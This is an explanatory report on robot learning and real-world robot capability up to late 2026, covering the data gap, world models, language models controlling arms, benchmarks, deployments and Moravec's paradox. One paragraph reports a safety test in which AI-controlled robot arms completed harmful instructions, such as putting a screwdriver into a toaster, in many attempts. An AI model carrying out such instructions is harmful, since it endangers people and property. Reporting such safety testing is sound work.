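A robot that copies a slow operator will tend to be slow as well, but it can improve by practising. The robot attempts the task, and a person or a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate from the camera images how likely an attempt is to succeed. Further training then makes the movements that raise this estimate more common. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind that also used corrections from human operators.

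Real practice is slow partly because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. Researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley built a system called ENPIRE that automates this, according to Particle News. AI coding agents reset the scene, test the robots, examine the failures and rewrite the training program, keeping the changes that raise the success rate. In June 2026 the researchers reported that two-armed robots had used the system to practise inserting graphics cards into motherboards and cutting zip ties. The approach suits workbench jobs, where software can check the result and undo it, but it would be harder to reset a kitchen after an attempt at cooking dinner.

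Other engineers train the simulator itself. A world model is a network that learns from video to predict what will happen next, including how the scene will change if the robot makes a certain movement. A robot can then practise inside an interactive video, and nobody has to write equations for how a shirt crumples. The self-driving companies Wayve and Waymo already train their cars this way, according to the Hindustan Times. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes world-action models, which are video-generating networks adapted to control a robot directly, for example by generating a video of the task and working out the movements from it.

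World models are poor at simulating situations outside their training data. They also share the weakness Goldberg found in ordinary simulators, because a video can look right when its forces are wrong. Somebody still has to collect data from the real world, and Goldberg's best-known argument is about how long that would take.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. He takes the conversion from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not show the arithmetic, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would read about 126 million words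 a year and need roughly 89,000 years to finish.

Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved the robot. When Goldberg wrote in August 2025, the largest reported teleoperated dataset held about one year of recordings. A large group of people and robots had collected it in less than a year. At one year of data per year, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

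Other collections are larger, though they contain different things:

| Data | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| Text and images used to train a large model, as reading or viewing time | 100,000 |
| YouTube videos, by Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |
| Generalist's recordings of manipulation, November 2025 | 31 |
| Ambi's parcel-handling robots, over four years | 22 |
| Largest teleoperated dataset, August 2025 | 1 |
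| Toyota's pretraining data | 0.2 |

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that have sorted more than 100 million parcels at about seven seconds each, so the data is plentiful but mostly shows one kind of job. Generalist, a startup that trains robot models, announced in November 2025 that it had more than 270,000 hours of varied manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would have had about 85 years of data by the autumn of 2026, still less than a thousandth of 100,000 years.

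The weakest assumption behind the 100,000-year figure is that the rate of collection stays constant. If the largest dataset doubled every year, one year of data would grow to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, that would take five years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in a decade, if someone funded it.

The calculation also treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot data as equivalent. A reader takes in about four words a second. Toyota's network produces twenty numbers ten times a second and receives several streams of images, so an hour of robot data contains much more. But most of these numbers are nearly the same as they were a tenth of a second earlier, and the thousandth recording of the same towel adds very little. It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.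 Pretraining already teaches a vision-language-action model something about what a cup is, so it doesn't have to learn that from robot data.

Online video would be the quickest way to close the gap. Goldberg's estimate for YouTube is probably too low, since YouTube has said that people upload about 500 hours of video a minute, or about 30,000 years of video a year. Goldberg argues that the difficulty is turning flat pictures into precise three-dimensional movements. Software can roughly track a hand in a video, but the result is too noisy to train robots reliably. He does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

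### How companies collect data

AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024, where people remotely operate robots in settings that include a mock convenience store. Asimov, a startup in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they do their ordinary jobs. It also runs a cleaning company, whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour clean is free and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because repeat visits to the same home yield less new data. Its rival Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour and sends a humanoid robot, according to the Hindustan Times. Some companies and laboratories, including Toyota's, also use hand-held devices that let people record demonstrations without a robot.

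Goldberg prefers data from robots already doing useful work. He calls this a "data flywheel" because the data improves the robots and prepares them for similar jobs. A general-purpose robot would collect the most varied data, but nobody has one yet, so he suggests starting with jobs in which the objects vary but little else does, such as sorting parcels. He would combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one part at a time. Ambi's robots work this way, and a person helps when they drop a package, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but Waymo's taxis also collect data while they work.

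### Will more data be enough?

Few people on either side think that learning from data will fail altogether. Goldberg accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. He disagrees with the other side about timing. The Robot Report lists Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who expect the approach that produced chatbots to give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Musk is developing humanoids at Tesla, and Huang sells the chips that train them.

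Toyota's experiments give some support to the optimists. The researchers pretrained networks on a quarter, half or all of their own tasks, or on all of them plus public data, then fine-tuned each network on only 15 per cent of the usual demonstrations for five difficult simulated tasks. Performance improved measurably with each increase in pretraining data. The amount of pretraining mattered less when there were plenty of demonstrations of the test task itself. But Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 500,000 times as much data as Toyota's whole collection, and nobody knows whether the improvement would continue up to that scale.

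More data has also made up for some missing hardware. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require force sensors, which Physical Intelligence's robots lacked. "Apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works," he said. In August 2026 Generalist showed a model, GEN-1.5, that could do a task after a single human demonstration. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl that a block had to go into, the model removed the paper without being told to. The company's chief executive, Pete Florence, saw this as evidence that the ability to generalise came from physical data and not just from the underlying language model. But this was a company demonstration, and it doesn't separate the two sources as cleanly as Physical Intelligence's comparison did.

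Fu (2026), however, argues in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, that robots do not yet benefit from scaling as language models do, because robot data is expensive. Rivière and Denain found that very few demonstrations show success with new objects and in new places, though most uses of robots depend on it. The kind of data may therefore matter more than the number of hours. Ten thousand hours of data from ten thousand kitchens should be more useful than ten thousand hours from one kitchen, but also cost more to collect.

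### Language models as robot controllers

The data gap calculation also assumes that the missing data has to come from robots. General language models offer a test of this, since they have learned mostly from the internet. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model only for planning. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but other software moved the arm. Researchers have since let models control the movements as well, by giving them camera images and having them output a new position for the gripper.

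Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in this way. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen and attempted tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, a model received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and several completed none. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86 per cent on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots.

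Some of the difficulty was in locating objects. The researchers gave the models a movable red marker on the gripper's camera image that showed which object was under it and how far away that point was. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference.

Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, editing or replacing each movement it proposed. Every model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone, because the models often overruled movements that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, the strongest models sometimes succeeded.

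Legged robots were harder still, because balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models managed one every few seconds. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to let the models catch up, none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Models were much better at writing programs that control a robot. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that in another Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had the year before. The human team had used an older AI model, however, and the dog still failed to fetch a ball.

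GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months after Anthropic's report, was much better at steering an arm directly. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of the robot-testing company Robocurve, told Understanding Robots that Astra succeeded at putting a block into a bowl 95 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Robocurve also tested whether general models and MolmoAct2, the successor to MolmoAct, would carry out harmful instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that, of the tasks each model attempted, Astra completed 60 of 97, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80 and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. General models had overtaken at least one specialist on these tasks.

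Astra's skill probably doesn't come from having learned how robots move. A general model normally outputs the position of the gripper, and conventional software works out the joint angles. When researchers had Astra output the joint positions itself in *Embo-Harness* (2026), its scores fell by 23 to 32 points, to between 17 and 27. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) attributes the success of general models to abilities that emerge from training on an enormous amount of general data, and argues that specialist models are limited by the amount and variety of robot data. But OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can say how much robot footage Astra learned from.

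If that explanation is right, a robot may need much less robot data than Goldberg's comparison implies to recognise objects and decide what to do with them. The same may not be true of tasks that require precise contact. Astra briefly led specialist models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated manipulation tasks, because it excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. But it struggled to insert tubes into a rack, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The best specialists had the opposite strengths, and a few more precision tasks in the benchmark could have changed the ranking.

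Other tests found the same pattern. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three of the four were nearly perfect at following instructions, and all of them scored lowest on general manipulation. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks with real arms. Leet, Menon and colleagues concluded that the models could do a variety of things but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of movements.

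Grasping remained a weakness in November 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. All nine models got full marks for steering it through a warehouse, Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 overall, against 46 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

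Speed and cost are improving faster, partly because engineers can improve the software around a model without changing the model. Robocurve tested Astra on standing three bottles upright with real robot arms. At first it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and a computing cost of $164 per attempt. With new tools that let it send several movements at once and vary their speed, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of four minutes and a cost of about $13 per attempt. A person could do it in a few seconds. Astra is far too big to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model for when its connection fails.

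A general model could also help to produce the data that robots lack. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), researchers gave such a model examples of successful demonstrations and corrections, and let it control a robot directly. Its attempts became new training recordings, which a small, fast model running on the robot could learn from. With this method, more computing power could produce more robot data without a human operator. For now, it will probably produce many examples of moving blocks and few of inserting keys, because general models are weakest at the precise work for which recordings are scarce.

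## What could robots do, and not do, by late 2026?

By the end of 2026 robots were unloading trucks and picking goods for paying customers, mostly in warehouses. In demonstrations they could also fold clothes, wash a greasy pan and make a sandwich, but they often failed and usually needed training on the particular task first. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell robots, and few people outside those companies have checked them.

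### Epoch AI's assessment

The broadest outside assessment is the February 2026 Epoch AI report by Rivière and Denain. They chose 14 tasks, partly for their economic importance, and looked for the best robot at each, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that act without human control, which rules out most industrial robots now in use. For each task they considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Then they placed the task at one of five levels:

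| Level | Meaning | Handling tasks | Movement tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants | None |
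| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | None | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Customers pay for it and it has proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items | Manoeuvring underwater |

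All three movement tasks had reached the top two levels, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had. Other researchers might have picked different tasks, and Rivière and Denain had to rely heavily on companies' own videos and claims, but the difference is large.

Warehouse picking is the handling task at the top level. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm in an area closed to people, takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the success rate in such warehouses above 99 per cent, and possibly at 99.9 per cent.

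Package sorting was a level or two behind. Figure had released an uncut one-hour video in which its humanoid moved parcels between conveyor belts. It handled cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, and spread out plastic packages so a scanner could read their barcodes. Figure claimed 95 per cent accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and Rivière and Denain knew of no warehouse that used it.

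How well robots fold laundry depends largely on the garment. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent on jeans. Its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. The company's robot later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. Towels and napkins are flat and nearly identical, however, so Rivière and Denain still placed household laundry at the laboratory stage.

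For cable insertion, they asked for a robot that could connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer, which then had to start up normally. No robot had tried this. One research robot inserted four types of connector with 100 per cent success, taking 27 seconds each, but the connectors were rigid and easy to reach. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoids plugged connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99 per cent reliability. Flexible cables are harder to handle because they twist and sag, but the robots did not have to work inside a cramped case.

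The closest thing to furniture assembly was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It worked with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. Cooking had produced more demonstrations, including an omelette, shrimps and meat on a flat grill, but people had already peeled and cut the ingredients, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. Slow recovery from mistakes is also a problem in cooking, because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again.

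### Benjie Holson's Olympics

Benjie Holson wrote his list of tasks in September 2025 because the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had disappointed him. He thought people cared less about robots that box than about robots that do their chores. In Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), he filmed himself doing each task in a silver suit and offered real medals. To win one, a company had to send in an uncut video at normal speed of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. By January 2026, robots had done 12 of the 15 tasks:

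| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier version) |
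| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence described its ten tasks as a side project. Its fine-tuned π0.6 model had an average success rate of 52 per cent.

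Physical Intelligence acknowledged that its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and that the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. The use of the tool probably explains why Scientific American counted eleven completed tasks. In Holson's key task, somebody drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot must turn the right key around without putting it down. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked the key up from a table and could use a second gripper.

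In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. He wrote that robots seemed to have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". A robot can fold towels slowly, but patience does not help with several of the new tasks, such as catching a thrown egg, driving in a nail with an ordinary hammer, or throwing a yo-yo. Other tasks require fine control of something already in the hand, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback, or sorting five playing cards while hiding them from an opponent. The list also includes putting a cover on a duvet, for which Holson's rules allow 46 minutes.

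More than seven months later, a reporter for Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of the new tasks. Robots had completed nearly all of the first list within three months. The lack of announcements doesn't prove that no robot could do the new tasks, since companies may have been busy with paying customers. But publicizing a success would have taken little effort, and Physical Intelligence had been quick to do so the first time.

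### Robots at work

The largest commercial deployments handle boxes. In December 2026 Boston Dynamics said that its Stretch robots had unloaded 50 million boxes and were now handling about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Even a 99.9 per cent success rate would mean about 800 failures a week, but a warehouse can cope with that because somebody can pick up a dropped box. In 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, which can pick, stow and consolidate 75 per cent of the items in Amazon's warehouses, according to The Robot Report.

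In April 2026 the Chinese company Robotera began a trial with China Post in Hangzhou, where 45 of its humanoids now lift parcels, turn them the right way up, reject odd ones and place the rest on platforms that feed a sorting line. The company says throughput rose from 500 or 600 parcels an hour to about 1,200 at its peak, with accuracy above 90 per cent (*Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году*, 2026, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report). It is unclear whether the 1,200 is for one robot or the whole site. One robot sorting that many would take three seconds over each parcel, about as fast as a person, but if all 45 share the work, each robot takes more than two minutes per parcel. At the peak rate, accuracy above 90 per cent could still mean nearly 120 mistakes an hour.

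Robotera plans to send thousands of robots to logistics centres in 2027, but it has not named the sites or the customers. The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the American company Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Humanoids in factories mostly load and unload machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a workshop where 15 Kuavo humanoids handle parts for car wheels. At first they could not grip the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. They now succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but a loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with 15 for a skilled worker and 10 for a fixed arm. The factory uses them because it changes products often, and a fixed arm would need new tooling each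 time.

After a year, the Kuavo robots had handled about 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At the stated speed, one robot would need roughly 600 to 670 hours to handle that many parts, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all of them. Each robot had worked for less than 70 hours in the year, or under two working weeks. City News Service reports that humanoids are unlikely to take over more technical work in car plants, such as wiring and welding, for at least eight years.

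One of the few figures from an outside observer is less flattering. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a robot from the company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

Homes have hardly any robots beyond vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The American company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, Neo, in late 2025 and planned to ship the first ones in 2026. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but they take about ten times as long as a person to take out trash, and human operators have to handle many unusual cases.

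Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents fail in roughly one attempt in three. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), the index also gives robots a failure rate of about 88 per cent on household tasks. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and a different set of chores would give a different number, but Moravec would have expected the robots to do worse.

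### How many humanoids, and what for?

Estimates of the number of humanoids vary with the definition. The German research institute MERICS estimated that Chinese factories made about 12,800 in 2025, according to HuffPost's Greek edition. City News Service gives about 18,000 shipments within China that year and a forecast of 62,500 for 2026. The research group Omdia found that AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). China already had over two million ordinary industrial robots, so even the higher 2025 estimate for humanoids is less than 1 per cent of that number.

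Most of the new robots don't do the work their makers advertise. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the Hindustan Times. That leaves less than 40 per cent for factories, warehouses, shops and homes combined. Shipments are therefore a better measure of investment and public interest than of what robots can do.

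### The 2026 robot games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots, up from 280 teams and about 500 robots the year before. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres and that the robot Tiangong Ultra cut its 100-metre time from 8.86 seconds to 8.64 in the final. One robot hit the barrier at the end of that race and caught fire, as a photograph in OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) shows.

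Tiangong Ultra ran 400 metres alone in 38.15 seconds, but its team took 4 minutes and 11 seconds to run the 4 × 100 metre relay, more than six times as long, and no other team finished. A team member said that one of the biggest challenges was passing the baton, because the robots could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

About half the events were not sports. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, found these more interesting than the races and singled out a contest to pick up beans with tweezers. Several events took place in working buildings. At a Beijing hotel, each robot had 30 minutes to take luggage to a room, restock towels and water, remove the dirty linen and make the bed. In a smart apartment, 38 teams tidied a living room, folded clothes, and washed and hung out laundry. Partway through, each robot had to stop to bring in a parcel,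 then resume its chores. If a person intervened, the judges gave the run half weight, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). Most of the robots at the 2025 games had been remotely controlled, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026).

The firefighting event was a good test of how robots cope outdoors. Each robot had 30 minutes at a real fire station to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light interfered with the robots. A team using a Tiangong robot, the same brand as the winning sprinter, completed one of the three tasks. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress*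 (2026) noted that robots also struggled to hammer nails.

The organisers plan more cooking and ironing for 2027, according to Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026). Jonathan Hurst, whose company makes humanoids for warehouses, told OPB that the real measure of progress will be hours of autonomous work that produces economic value.

### How demonstrations mislead

Remote operation is the simplest way to make a robot look more capable than it is. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them. Epoch's researchers also doubted that Neo was acting by itself in 1X's video of it watering plants. A remotely controlled demonstration shows that the robot's body is good enough, but that is not new. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots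 for Any Task* that robots could already clean a whole house more than a decade ago if a person controlled them.

Companies can also choose which attempts to show. A robot that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the company can publish that one. Many videos are sped up, some tenfold, which hides how slow the robots are. Holson tried to prevent this by requiring normal speed. His second list kept the ban on cuts but dropped the speed rule, and he joked that companies would never comply with it.

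Success at a task may also mean less than it appears to. Some of Holson's readers complained that robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without getting anything very clean. He responded with a new task that requires the robot to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

It is hard to tell from a video how much a robot depends on the setting it was trained in. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. They took this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. Viewers naturally assume that the robot can use keys, as they would of a person who had just opened a door. Holson told Scientific American that the company's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

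Shared tests could help, but they are expensive because they need real robots or large simulations, and they can be abused. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot-control programs. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges but often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations. By leaving evaluations unfinished, a team could keep only the results it liked.

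### The arithmetic of long tasks

A short demonstration can hide a reliability problem that shows up in longer work. The calculation is the one Moravec faced with the Stanford Cart, where every step had to succeed. This table extends it to more reliable robots and longer tasks, and the last column allows the robot to try each step a second time if the first attempt fails:

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 20 steps, with one retry each |
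|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

If failures are independent, a robot would need to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time to finish a 20-step task 99 per cent of the time without retries. In practice, something like poor light may affect every step, so a robot can fail completely one day and do well the next.

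Retries help a lot. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and can retry a failed step once, its chance of failing the same step twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and it finishes about 95 per cent of its 20-step tasks. But retrying works only if the robot notices the failure and the failure leaves things as they were. One firefighting team at the games programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and to stop when it saw white smoke. A robot can use a similar check to retry when a box slips back onto a conveyor belt, but it can't undo breaking an egg.

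Reliability also matters in short, repetitive tasks. A Kuavo robot succeeds 98 per cent of the time and takes 35 to 40 seconds a cycle, so it fails about once every half hour and a person has to stay nearby. At 99.9 per cent it would fail about once every ten hours, and one person could look after many robots. A factory manager might therefore gain more from fewer failures than from more speed, particularly if the robot can work through the night.

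### Trained robots and untrained adults

Galbot had to train its robot on every new item that the pharmaceutical warehouse began to stock, whereas a new employee could take an unfamiliar box off the shelf on the first morning. A company can pay for this training when a job involves a fixed set of objects. The same approach wouldn't work in a home, because people buy new pans and move the furniture, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time.

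There are signs of progress in transferring skills to new settings. Besides the laundry result, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain considered laundry and tidying the exceptions among household tasks, and found that transfer to new kitchens, appliances and half-full dishwashers was largely untested. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data as the last, so days of collection become weeks or months.

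This also explains why robots that can learn nearly any single task have not replaced more workers. Companies can train a robot for one job with enough effort, but conventional automation has usually already taken over the jobs that justify that effort. The work that remains tends to change from day to day.

Robots are also limited to short jobs. Most of the impressive demonstrations last a few minutes, and Holson's two "long-horizon" tasks, frying an egg and taking out the trash, take a person less than five minutes. An untrained adult can spend a whole afternoon putting a bed together, keeping track of which screws are left and going back to fix a panel that is the wrong way round. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence added a memory to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes. It compresses what the robot has seen into text and covers up to the last 15 minutes.

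Some roboticists expect language models to solve this part of the problem. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them together. He predicted that a robot would be assembling copies of itself in less than two years. Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI likewise wants robotics companies to focus on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general-purpose AI companies.

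Anthropic's tests of language models as supervisors give this idea partial support. Earlier models destroyed most of the robot model's performance when they supervised it, while the best current ones preserve most of it. Planning may also be hard to separate cleanly from physical work, because people often change a plan when they feel or see something halfway through, such as a screw that won't tighten. The robot would have to notice the problem and report it to the planner.

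## Why did machines master language before they mastered hands?

By late 2026 the best language models could solve nearly every problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath, but none of the nine models that Artificial Analysis tested could put laundry into a washing machine. Moravec's paradox, which many people would cite as the explanation, only describes a pattern, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern exists.

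### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton University, sets out his case in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026). His target is the popular version of the paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa. To test it, someone would have to choose a set of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan says that nobody has done this, and that the answer would depend on which tasks went into the set. His examples make a grid:

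| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Soccer is easy for people and hard for machines. Researchers are interested in it because people prove that it can be done, so it is a good test of progress. Web search is hard for people and easy for machines, and companies invest in it because it makes people much more productive. Every day, programmers solve tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring brightness, without publishing anything. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, because they make no progress on them. If people ignore these last two groups, the remaining tasks are bound to suggest that whatever is hard for humans is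 easy for machines, and vice versa.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 150 are easy for both people and AI, 150 are hard for both, and 50 fall into each of the other two cells. Human and machine difficulty then go together, with a correlation of +0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Now suppose that people talk about all the tasks in the mismatched cells but only one in ten of the others. That leaves 15 tasks that are easy for both and 15 that are hard for both, and the correlation becomes

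(15 × 15 − 50 × 50) / (65 × 65) ≈ −0.54.

Nobody has a list of every task, so the real numbers are unknown. But within some fixed sets of tasks, researchers have found that the tasks that are harder for people are usually harder for machines too. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) covers five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The average correlation between a puzzle's difficulty for people and for an AI model was between 0.59 and 0.72, depending on the model. For a few combinations of model and puzzle, such as GPT and Sudoku, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero.

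*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer. The agents did badly on 76 per cent of the tasks that people expected to be hard for humans, 57 per cent of the medium ones and 44 per cent of the easy ones. The researchers attributed the failures on easy tasks mainly to the need to perceive the screen and interact with it.

Perception also stood out in *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand other people's minds. Models mostly did better on the kinds of question that human experts agreed on more. The experts agreed on every question about perception, but the models averaged less than 30 per cent on them. Expert agreement is only a rough guide to a question's difficulty, and answering questions about perception is different from perceiving.

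Moravec claimed only that perception and mobility are harder for computers than intelligence tests and checkers, which is easier to defend than the popular version of his paradox. One reader of AI as Normal Technology replied to Narayanan that nobody had meant the claim to cover every task. Another argued that physical tasks are harder because they involve far more information. A chess position fits in 32 bytes, because each of the 64 squares holds one of twelve kinds of piece or nothing, which takes four bits to record. A camera picture of a million points takes about a million bytes, and it leaves out the weight and slipperiness of everything in it.

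A third reader complained that "hard" lumps together tasks that are difficult to learn, slow or unpleasant. Searching the web, for example, is easy for anyone who can read, though it may be slow. This is a fair criticism of Narayanan's grid, and it applies equally to the paradox.

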